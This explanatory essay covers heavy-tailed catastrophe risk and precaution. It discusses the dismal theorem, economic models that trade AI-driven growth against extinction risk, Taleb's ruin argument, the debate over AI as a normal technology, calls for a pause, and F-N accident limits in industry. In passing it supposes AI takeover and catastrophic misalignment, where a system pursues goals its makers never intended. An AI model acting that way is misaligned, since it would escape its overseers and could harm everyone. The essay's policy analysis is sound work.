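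Millner's extension shows that the theorem can apply to real policy choices, and that a catastrophe matters to a decision only if the decision changes the catastrophe's probability or size. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid strike so large that nothing could stop it. The strike might dominate the expected loss, but it would not affect how much to spend on deflecting asteroids.

### Whether the worst case is infinitely bad

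With η above 1, the standard utility function makes zero consumption infinitely bad. Nordhaus supposes that deflecting a killer asteroid costs $10 trillion. The function then implies that society should pay even if the chance of a strike is one in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, therefore assumes that marginal utility stops rising above some temperature. He compares two distributions for warming by the end of the century, an exponential and a power law with an alpha of 4/3, which both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. Consumption is 1/(1 + T), where T is the warming in degrees, and η is 2. These expected marginal utilities come from his formulas, and a higher value justifies more spending on prevention.

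| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 50°C | 13.0 | 39 |
| Never | 13 | Infinite |

With a limit at 6°C, the exponential distribution justifies more spending than the heavy-tailed power law because it makes moderate warming more likely. The chance of more than 2°C of warming is 36% under the exponential, compared with 23% under the power law. Pindyck concludes that the debate over heavy and light tails is misplaced, since the whole distribution and the harm at each point matter.

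Pindyck is right that a heavy tail alone doesn't justify a stricter policy. But the table also supports Weitzman's earlier argument that removing the infinity leaves a large number that depends on an arbitrary limit. The exponential column barely changes once the limit passes 10°C, while the power-law column keeps growing. This is the same problem as the ceiling on deaths, except that the unknown limit is on how bad we judge the worst outcome to be.

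Weitzman also replies that Nordhaus uses the same type of utility function in his own models. If the function gives absurd results for extreme losses, those models are unreliable for extreme losses too. This is a fair reply, but the same problem applies to Weitzman's own analysis.

Millner finds only the criticism about utility convincing among those he reviews. He adds that limiting each person's utility may not solve the problem. If people differ in how much they fear catastrophe, adding up their preferences can make catastrophe infinitely bad for society even though it isn't for any member. The result can then depend on a tiny, very cautious minority. How bad a society should consider its own destruction is partly an ethical question, which more data on the tail would not answer.

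One of Weitzman's most striking numbers involves no heavy tail, only a probability of destruction and a value placed on survival. If society values its survival at 1,000 times its yearly consumption and η is 2, it should give up 83% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of destruction. Utility measured from the floor is then 1,001 − 1/C, which equals 1,000 at today's consumption (C = 1). A 0.5% chance of losing all of it lowers expected utility by 5, and so does cutting consumption to a sixth. If survival is valued at 100 times yearly consumption, the figure is 33%.

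The amounts society would pay to avoid different catastrophes also can't simply be added up. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10% of its income to avoid if it were the only one. Paying to avoid all twelve would take 120% of its income. A government therefore has to compare threats with each other. Avoiding one risk may seem worth almost any price when considered alone, but may justify much less spending when the same budget must also cover pandemics and nuclear war.

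### Whether large benefits cancel large harms

Returns to innovation are also highly skewed. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight data sets on inventions and found that the most valuable tenth captured between 48% and 93% of the returns. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, 2003) used owners' estimates of what their German patents were worth and found that a lognormal distribution fit best of those it tried.

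In *The Size Distribution of Innovations Revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2007) agree that the distributions look roughly lognormal overall but find a power law in the tail. Alpha is about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns and 3 to 5 for citations from other patents. So by some estimates, financial returns are as heavy-tailed as wars and nuclear losses. Choosing between a lognormal and a power law is no easier here than it was for data breaches.

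These studies mostly measure what the owner of one invention earned. They leave out most of the benefit to customers and later inventors, which is the main reason to care about general-purpose technologies. So they are better evidence that benefits can be heavy-tailed than of how large the benefits of AI might be.

For an investor, skewed returns are a good reason to back many risky projects. Each failure costs at most the money put in, and one success can pay for all the failures. A government can apply the same reasoning to research grants. The reasoning works less well for a technology that could injure people who never invested in it, because their losses can be far larger than the investor's stake.

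Even when the same people receive the gains and bear the losses, the two may not cancel. Imagine a coin toss that multiplies everyone's consumption by a random factor on heads and divides it by such a factor on tails. The factor is at least 1 and has a power-law tail with an alpha of 0.7, so its mean is infinite. If η is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and the gamble is exactly neutral because the logarithm of the factor averages only 1.43, and utility rises by that average on heads and falls by it on tails.

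If η is 2, utility is 1 − 1/C, up to a constant, so even unlimited wealth would raise utility by no more than halving consumption would lower it. The gamble is then infinitely bad, because heads raises utility by 0.59 on average while the average loss from tails is infinite. Putting a floor under consumption makes the loss finite, but its size then depends on where the floor is set. A heavy upside can therefore balance an equally heavy downside for people who are only mildly risk-averse, but not for people who are more risk-averse.

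That conclusion applies when the benefit is higher consumption, and it would change if the benefit were longer life. A medicine that saves a million people offsets an accident that kills a million, at least in a calculation that counts only deaths. So someone who expects AI to cure diseases has a stronger case for accepting risk than someone who expects it to make people richer.

### Weighing AI growth against extinction

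Several economists have built models of this trade-off for AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. Society decides how many years to run the AI, then switches it off and keeps the income reached by then.

In this model, society should keep running the AI as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 years of consumption, a threshold equal to the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones takes a year of life to be worth about 6 years of consumption today. If η is 1, that value rises by 0.1 a year, so society should run the AI for 40 years. By then consumption has grown about 55-fold, and the chance that everyone has died is about one in three. If η is 2, the value rises much faster, because richer people have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Society should then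 stop after about four and a half years, by which time the chance of extinction has reached 4%.

If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, society should never start, whatever η is. Starting would make sense only if a year of life were worth less than 5 years of consumption, and it is already worth 6.

Jones also finds that people would accept more risk from an AI if it lowered ordinary death rates. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by 1% a year. Halving the death rate raises their discounted life expectancy from 50 years to 67. For that gain alone, they would accept up to a 25% chance of immediate extinction.

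In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask what one-off risk of extinction a planner acting for everyone should accept. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster.) In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever without an AI takeover. With one, either everyone dies at once or consumption grows by 30% a year forever. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

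| Risk aversion (η) | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 1 in 87,000 |

Growiec and Prettner prefer an η of 1.5, which implies an acceptable risk of 0.28%. When η is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so no amount of growth can make up for a substantial chance of losing everything.

The exact figure is much less reliable, because it depends on how good life is today compared with no life at all. The published thresholds imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth no more than extinction, apparently because consumption is measured as yearly income in dollars and that level is set at one dollar. With η at 1.5, this ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. Substituting Jones's value into the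 model raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. That is still well below the 59% that the same substitution gives with η at 1, but it would make a technology with an estimated risk of 5% acceptable.

They also calculate what society should pay to remove the risk if AI development can't be stopped. With η at 1, it should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Because consumption is growing by 30% a year, this puts people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been, though in the first years they would live on an eighth of what they have now.

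Growiec and Prettner conclude from such figures that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That is plausible, since actual spending is a tiny fraction of the amounts they calculate. But those amounts are the value of removing the risk completely. To decide how much to spend, we need to know how much each extra billion dollars would reduce the risk, which the model doesn't include.

### Where the shape of the tail matters

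The shape of the tail doesn't affect the results of these two models, because in them everyone either dies or survives unharmed. The results depend on the probability of extinction, the growth rate, and how much people value additional consumption and years of life. Given a 5% chance of extinction, for example, the results are the same whether smaller AI accidents follow a power law, a lognormal or an exponential distribution.

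The shape of the tail would matter to anyone estimating that probability from smaller accidents. For wars, switching from a power law to a lognormal lowered the estimated chance of extinction from 1.7% per century to about one in 200,000. A growth model could give opposite recommendations with those two estimates, even if everyone agreed on the economics.

Including disasters short of extinction would also change the models' results. In the opening example, with an alpha of 0.7 and a ceiling of eight billion, events that kill everyone account for about 30% of expected deaths. A model with extinction as its only bad outcome would miss the other 70%. Extinction makes up a larger share of the expected harm if we also count the people who would never be born, or treat ruin as worse than the sum of the deaths.

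*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models harm that is not necessarily permanent. A new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous, and sectors that have adopted it may be unable to abandon it after a disaster. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that the technology is safe. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly, because adopting it before its dangers are clear risks greater losses.

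Waiting works less well when disasters are rarer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one causes a disaster every 20 years on average. After 20 quiet years, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8%. If a dangerous one causes a disaster only every 200 years, the chance has fallen only to about 18%. Gradual adoption is therefore a good way to learn about frequent accidents, but it reveals little about the rare ones that dominate expected harm when the tail is very heavy.

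## When a heavy tail justifies precaution

If the first clear evidence of a danger is the disaster itself, a government has to decide what to do before it has that evidence. Under precautionary rules, it acts on a threat before anyone has proved that the threat is real. Most of these rules don't depend on the shape of the tail, although people often defend them by pointing to heavy tails. A risk can deserve extreme caution without having a heavy tail.

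### Weak rules, strong rules and the worst case

The best-known weak rule comes from the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, the Rio wording only removes an excuse for doing nothing, while the Wingspread statement calls for action and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. For example, the Rio wording lets a government restrict a pesticide before scientists agree that it is harmful, while the Wingspread wording requires the manufacturer to show that it is safe.

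Decision theorists have tried to turn precaution into an exact rule. One candidate is maximin, choosing the option with the best worst case. Suppose a cautious option yields a benefit of 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while a bold option yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, the cautious option is better because 6 is more than 5. If good conditions have a 99% probability, following maximin means accepting an average benefit of about 7 instead of 14.9, which is hard to defend.

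The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that those people find unacceptable.
- The threat is realistic.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the cases meeting these conditions are easy ones. Nearly every decision rule recommends a precaution that prevents a catastrophe and has almost no downside, but regulators mostly face hard trade-offs.

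In harder cases, rules that all sound precautionary can lead to different choices. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that iron acetate might save. Losing the lake is a loss of 12, and the chemical's harm to land animals is a loss of 5. The worst case is a loss of 17 if people add the chemical and the lake dies anyway, and 12 if they do nothing, so doing nothing is better under maximin. Minimax regret instead compares each choice with the one that would have been best in hindsight. Adding the chemical when it fails makes the loss 5 greater than it had to be, while not adding it when it would have worked makes the loss 7 greater, so adding it is better under minimax regret.

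The legal scholar Cass Sunstein separates two reasons for precaution that the Rio Declaration combines. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that when a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. For example, a country could store seeds of its old crop varieties before farmers switch to a new one. For catastrophic harm, the paper recommends special precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends these partly on the grounds that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. These are mostly arguments for doing cost-benefit analysis properly. Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* goes further and supports maximin for potentially catastrophic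 risks to which science can't assign probabilities.

### The ruin argument

The argument that ties precaution most closely to heavy tails comes from Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. It has roughly these steps:

1. Ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can make up for it.
2. A small risk of ruin, taken again and again, becomes a near certainty.
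3. Where harm is heavy-tailed and can spread through a whole connected system, a quiet record can't rule out ruin.
4. People who propose an activity of that kind should therefore have to show with near-certainty that it is safe, and otherwise society should not allow it.

If the risk of ruin is p each year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. With a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of ruin is about 10% over a century and 63% over 1,000 years. Taleb and his coauthors conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

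That conclusion holds only if the annual risk stays roughly constant. If a risk of 0.1% a year halves every 50 years as people learn to control it, the chance that ruin ever happens is only about 7%. The eventual chance of ruin can also stay low if the 0.1% reflects uncertainty about whether the technology is dangerous at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology carries a 1% annual risk of ruin and a 90% chance that it is harmless. The risk in the first year is again 0.1%, but the chance of ruin never rises above 10%.

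Taleb and colleagues would answer that if one such gamble is reasonable, so is the next, and a society that accepts them all will eventually be ruined. This is a good argument for limiting total risk. A society that wanted no more than a 1% chance of ruin over 1,000 years could accept an average risk of about one in 100,000 a year from all its activities combined. But a limit on the total still allows some risks, and someone has to estimate them to apply it.

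Treating ruin as infinitely bad causes a different problem. Every option carries some chance of ruin, so every option has an infinite expected loss and the calculation can't rank them. The dismal theorem has a similar difficulty. The natural fix is to choose whatever makes ruin least likely, but that can favour a dangerous technology. Suppose humanity already faces a 0.1% yearly risk of ruin from other causes, and a new technology adds 0.02 percentage points but removes 0.05 by helping to stop pandemics. Adopting it lowers the chance of ruin over 1,000 years from 63% to 50%.

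Taleb's group distrusts this kind of reasoning. They argue that adding an intervention to ward off a threat tends to create new risks, and that removing the threat's cause is usually wiser. That is a sensible default for dangers that people create, but an asteroid isn't caused by any human activity that we could stop.

They also confine their rule to harms that are both heavy-tailed and systemic, meaning able to spread through the whole system. They accept cost-benefit analysis for small-scale nuclear power, which they exclude from the rule because they judge that its accidents stay local. The rule does cover genetically modified crops, because the crops can breed with wild plants and most people eat them. They base this classification on how engineered genes spread, and present no data on the size of losses.

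"The Precautionary Principle" makes a much weaker case for banning genetically modified crops than it does against repeatedly risking ruin. It argues that scientists can establish that a harm could spread everywhere without knowing what the harm would be. Even if that is true, a harm can reach everyone without causing ruin. Leaded petrol harmed people all over the world, yet countries phased it out and recovered.

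### Heavy tails and ruin are different things

A heavy tail is neither necessary nor sufficient for ruin. The 2014 paper makes it easy to treat "fat tails", "irreversible" and "systemic ruin" as a single property, because one column of a table lists all three and another lists their opposites.

The cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta and the number of records lost in data breaches both have very heavy tails, but a province could recover from the former and an economy from the latter. Whether a loss counts as ruin also depends on who bears it, since a breach can bankrupt a company without doing lasting damage to the economy.

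Ruin doesn't require a heavy tail. A machine that had a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, and otherwise did no harm, would have only two possible outcomes, so there would be no range of losses to fit a curve to. Small losses can also add up to ruin. A gambler who keeps betting $1 on a fair coin against an opponent who never runs out of money will eventually lose everything.

A heavy tail reduces the protection a reserve gives. Suppose an insurer's claims average $1 million and its premiums are 20% higher than the claims it expects. If the claims follow an exponential distribution, a reserve of $60 million leaves about a one in 26,000 chance that the insurer ever runs out of money, and doubling the reserve cuts this to about one in 580 million. If they follow a power law with an alpha of 2, doubling an already large reserve only halves the chance. If alpha is 1 or less and nothing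 caps the claims, the insurer will eventually run out of money whatever premium it charges.

One of the better arguments in the ruin paper is that doubts about a model call for more caution. If the tail is light, it makes no practical difference whether the chance of ruin is 10^−30 or 10^−40, but if the tail is heavy, the chance may be large enough for an error in the model to matter. The argument works when the doubt is about how widely outcomes vary, but doubt that the danger exists at all is a reason to lower the estimated chance of ruin.

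So the shape of the tail is evidence about the chance of ruin from causes like war, where ruin would be a larger version of past events, but not from causes that have no smaller versions.

The rules differ in which of these features they respond to:

| Rule | Shape of the tail | Irreversibility | Ignorance of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | Matters through expected harm | Matters if it raises the cost | Someone has to supply probabilities anyway |
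| Rio Declaration | Irrelevant | One of two triggers, with serious damage | No excuse for delay |
| Wingspread statement | Irrelevant | Not required | Counts against the proposer |
| Maximin | Irrelevant, apart from the worst outcome | Matters only if it makes the worst outcome worse | Makes no difference, since the rule ignores odds |
| Gardiner's version of maximin | Irrelevant | Can make an outcome unacceptable | Required |
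| Sunstein on irreversible harm | Irrelevant | Required | A reason to pay for an option |
| Sunstein on catastrophic harm | Matters through expected harm | Not required | Strengthens the case |
| Taleb and colleagues | Has to be heavy | Required | Strengthens the case |

Someone who follows maximin treats a one in ten chance of extinction the same as a one in a billion chance, so a better estimate of alpha would not change their decision. An argument from a heavy tail to a precaution has to rely on either expected harm or the chance of ruin, and both require at least a rough probability.

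### Why a single forecast misleads

Precaution also appeals because forecasts of heavy-tailed harms are poor. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) give the example of a lognormal distribution in which 85% of outcomes fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it. A forecaster who always predicted the median would look sensible in most years but would understate the average harm nearly eightfold. Taleb and his coauthors suggest treating the mean as impossible to forecast in practice when alpha is 2.5 or less.

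Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo were replying to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who warned in March 2020 that governments were responding to COVID-19 without reliable data. Ioannidis and colleagues later found that, for people under 65 in most of the hotbeds they studied, the daily risk of dying from the disease was comparable to the risk of dying while driving between 13 and 101 miles. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo object that car crashes aren't contagious. A person's risk of dying from a virus can equal their risk of dying in a crash, but only deaths from the virus can grow a thousandfold by next month.

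Their advice was to act early, while action would cause little disruption, by quarantining travellers and preventing gatherings where one person could infect many. They regard lockdowns as a consequence of failing to do so. Acting early is good advice for anything that grows exponentially, and it doesn't require a precise estimate of the tail, which helps because estimates of alpha for epidemics are very uncertain.

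They also say that a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off the plane while it is still possible. This is right for the passenger, who loses only a ticket and so, in Gardiner's terms, cares little about the gains from staying on board. It doesn't settle what a society should do about a general-purpose technology, because the society may care a great deal about the gains if rejecting the technology means giving up something as valuable as electricity.

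### Objections to precaution

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because every choice carries a risk, including doing nothing. For example, giving antibiotics to every surgical patient encourages resistant bacteria, but withholding them risks infections. Steel points out that requiring a minimum amount of evidence doesn't help when the evidence for both harms meets that minimum.

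Steel thinks the solution is proportionality, which means matching the response to the threat. A hospital could then give antibiotics only before the operations most likely to cause infection. Steel accepts that the idea needs more work, because a milder precaution can still do enough harm to trigger the principle. Matching a response to a threat also requires judging how likely and how large the threat is. That makes proportionality more sensible than the strong principle, but also closer to cost-benefit analysis.

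Taleb's group answers the same objection by applying the rule only to risks of ruin. Crossing a road is exempt because a pedestrian's death doesn't spread and humanity survives. This limit avoids paralysis as long as only one of the options risks ruin. It fails if people have plausible fears of ruin from both, as they might if building a technology could cause extinction but forgoing it might not prevent extinction either.

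Another objection is that precaution ignores benefits, which can be as heavy-tailed as harms. A rule that blocks many inventions will occasionally block one worth more than all the others together. Taleb and colleagues reply that after ruin, it no longer matters how good the best outcomes would have been. They compare growing genetically modified crops to prevent famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison is fair if the crops could cause ruin and there are other ways to feed people, but Taleb and colleagues assume the first condition, which critics dispute.

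Critics also worry that a tiny, unproved chance of disaster could justify almost anything. Taleb and his coauthors consider the complaint that their logic would have us act as if the Loch Ness monster existed. They answer that the monster could harm people only in the lake. They also dismiss the fear that scratching one's nose might set off a global disaster, since nature has survived trillions of small disturbances. Gardiner similarly requires that a threat be realistic. These tests easily exclude far-fetched cases, but they help much less with a new technology, where the main dispute is often about whether the threat is realistic.

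### AI as a normal technology

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies a moderate form of precaution to AI. A "black swan" is Taleb's term for an extreme event that people fail to predict but find easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that AI companies underinvest in preventing such events because they compete on performance and society bears the harm they cause.

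Kolt wants regulators to anticipate large-scale harm, use several strategies that are unlikely to fail together, choose ones that can scale up, keep testing new ones, and give more weight to worst cases in cost-benefit analysis. The extra weight makes sense as a correction if analysts tend to leave worst cases out. If they already count them properly, it is a choice to be risk-averse and needs a separate defence. A society could recover from many of Kolt's examples, such as crop failures and broken infrastructure, so the argument relies more on large and unpredictable harm than on ruin.

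The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against drastic precautions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will spread over decades because organisations change slowly. A normal technology can still be important in their sense, since they count electricity and the Internet as normal too.

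Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and research could help find out. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended, in the same category. They recommend reducing the uncertainty before imposing restrictions that people could reasonably reject.

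AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that a risk should get low priority because it is speculative. The asteroid comparison is weak in one respect, because astronomers could measure the orbit without making a collision more likely, whereas developers learn about powerful AI systems partly by building them. Still, the category of speculative risk corrects an error in the ruin argument. As in the earlier example, a risk that may not exist doesn't add up to certain ruin over time, but a 10% chance that it exists would be far too large to set aside.

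Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, through measures such as early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of failures, and help for defenders to adopt AI. They prefer this to nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. If everyone relies on only a few models, a single flaw can affect every user, and the policy can fail after one leak.

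That argument is consistent with the causes of heavy tails, since shared components make the largest failure larger. But an attacker can also copy a freely available model, and nobody can recall it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still promote them, but cautiously, and would be ready to change course.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions need the strongest justification when they act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden people who aren't directly responsible, or bypass normal lawmaking. One of their examples is encryption software, which the American government once tried to restrict because criminals could use it. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis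 of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, and that AI has no such bottleneck. They argue that if controls delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, governments should use those months to screen orders for synthetic DNA and protect hospitals and power grids.

This is a strong case for resilience against cyberattacks and other disasters that leave most of society intact. The case is weaker for ruin, because nobody can recover from it and past success in adapting can't show that the next technology is survivable. Resilience helps there only if it stops a disaster before it reaches everyone. Resilience also has to be built, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is poor at the coordination this requires, which is one reason why restricting a few companies looks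 attractive.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restate the position in terms that leave more room for precaution. The 2025 essay rejected the idea of a sudden take-off in AI abilities and the need to plan for one. In the new essay, they expect abilities to keep improving quickly, take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and accept that slowing change can gain valuable time. They still hold that human institutions will set the pace of AI's effects, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

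### The case for a pause

Advocates of a pause take a position closer to the Wingspread statement. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and to develop such systems only once they were confident that the risks were manageable. A second statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk now back calls to slow down. Samrat X and Sharma suspect self-serving motives but think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

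A temporary pause is easier to defend than a permanent ban because it resembles Sunstein's option and only delays the benefits of AI. Suppose a one-year pause forfeits 3% of the welfare AI would add, and that AI would add as much welfare as people already have. The pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of ruin by more than about 1.5 percentage points. If AI would add nine times as much as people already have, the threshold rises only to 2.7 points. It can never exceed 3, because ruin would destroy the added benefits too.

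That calculation depends on how much a pause would lower the chance of ruin, not on the shape of the tail. A pause could lower the chance a lot if researchers used the time to make AI safer, or not at all if less careful developers caught up. It could even raise the chance if it left the least careful developers in the lead.

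## How other industries set limits on rare large accidents

Regulators of chemical plants, reactors, dams and aircraft limit how often serious accidents may happen, usually with stricter limits for larger ones, and rarely ban or pause the activity. Many use an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. If a plant has one accident every 100 years on average, and one accident in ten kills at least 50 people, F is one in 1,000 per year when N is 50.

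The F-N curve is the survival function multiplied by the number of accidents per year. On logarithmic axes, a power law therefore appears as a straight line with a slope of −alpha.

### From Farmer's line to the F-N curve

In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed judging each possible reactor accident by its estimated frequency and the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. Griesmeyer and Okrent's *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* reproduces the line he drew between acceptable and unacceptable accidents. The line had a slope of −1.5, so an accident that released ten times as much iodine had to be about 32 times rarer. Farmer wanted fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year.

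Farmer's line limited the frequency of each accident separately, whereas an F-N curve adds up the frequencies of all accidents above a given size. If the line limits the total frequency in each tenfold band of sizes, a reactor that follows it has an alpha of 1.5. Each band then does about a third as much harm as the band below, so most of the harm comes from small releases. But Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) interpret Farmer's lines as probability densities, which would make alpha 0.5. Each band would then do about three times as much harm as the band below, and most of the harm would come from enormous releases. In *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, Beninson and Lindell warn against confusing such boundary curves with densities.

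In 1978 G. H. Kinchin of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed limits on deaths instead of radioactive releases. Kinchin wanted the total risk from 100 British reactors to be roughly comparable with the risk from meteorites, and allotted each reactor a hundredth of that total.

### British and Dutch limits

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2001, treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 a year. The limit comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from the local industrial plants just tolerable after improvements.

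HSE describes its criteria as guidelines and warns that they may not be suitable for burst dams or crowd crushes. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, F-N charts are the most widely used criteria of this kind in dam safety elsewhere.

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the general formula for a limit line:

F(N) ≤ C / N^s

where C sets the height of the line and s is its slope. (The textbook calls the slope alpha, which here means the tail exponent.) The Dutch line for industrial sites has a C of 0.001 and a slope of 2. The Dutch official gazette, Staatscourant (2012), gives a separate line for routes that carry dangerous goods. The British limit is a single point, so the table extends it with a slope of 1 for comparison.

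| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended with a slope of 1 | Dutch line, industrial sites | Dutch line, transport routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |

At 1,000 deaths, the Dutch line for industrial sites is 10,000 times stricter than the extended British one. In practice the difference was smaller. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guidance note for Dutch local authorities, explains that the Dutch line was a guide value, not a hard legal limit, so municipalities had some freedom to depart from it.

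The Netherlands has since moved away from the F-N test. Its new Environment Act still requires authorities to consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, but *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* notes that they no longer have to calculate an F-N curve. An evaluation found that the curve did not match how officials and residents think about danger, so planners now start from maps of areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors.

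Britain does not strictly enforce its limit either. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction when the only concern is the number of people one accident could kill. Official estimates from the 2000s put about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites above a similar limit.

### What the slope means

An accident that kills 1,000 people has to be ten times rarer than one that kills 100 if the slope is 1, and a hundred times rarer if the slope is 2. TU Delft calls a slope of 1 risk-neutral and a slope of 2 risk-averse. A regulator who wanted only to reduce expected deaths would have no reason to choose a slope of 2. The usual argument for it is that the public minds one accident with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 accidents with one death each.

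Regulators choose the slope of the limit, whereas alpha depends on the technology. If alpha is smaller than the slope, the technology's F-N curve falls more slowly than the limit line and eventually crosses it. For example, a site with an alpha of 0.7 that just meets the Dutch limit at 10 deaths exceeds it 20-fold at 100 deaths and 400-fold at 1,000. If alpha is larger than the slope, a site that meets the limit for the smallest accidents also meets it for larger ones.

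The term "risk-neutral" is slightly misleading when tails are heavy. A system that follows a limit line with a slope of 1 has an alpha of 1, so its expected number of deaths still depends on the largest accident the line covers.

### One limit, two tails

Suppose a rule allows an event that kills 1,000 or more people once in 10,000 years, and two systems exactly meet this limit. In the first, alpha is 2, so such an event kills 2,000 people on average and the system causes 0.2 expected deaths a year. In the second, alpha is 0.7 and deaths are capped at eight billion. If any event that would exceed the cap is counted as eight billion deaths, such an event kills about 390,000 people on average and the system causes about 39 expected deaths a year.

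A limit at one point cannot distinguish the two systems, although one is nearly 200 times as deadly as the other. The accident record would not help much either, since each system has such an event only once in 10,000 years. The difference in expected deaths also depends on the ceiling. With a ceiling of one million deaths, the second system causes about 2.4 expected deaths a year, and the first still causes 0.2.

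Extending the limit to events of every size would fix this. If the rule continued as a line with a slope of 1 up to eight billion deaths, all of the second system's events would have to be about 118 times rarer, which would lower its expected toll to 0.33 deaths a year. But the regulator would then have to verify that the yearly chance of an event killing everyone is below one in 80 billion.

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a different test, which TU Delft describes. It adds the expected number of deaths per year to three times the standard deviation of yearly deaths. The sum must stay below 100 for a risk like driving, and below a smaller number for risks that people do not choose. In the example, the first system scores about 170 and the second, which has the heavier tail, scores about 1.1 million. The second score falls to about 3,300 if the ceiling is one million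 deaths. Without a ceiling, neither system has a finite standard deviation, so the regulator has to know the ceiling to apply the test.

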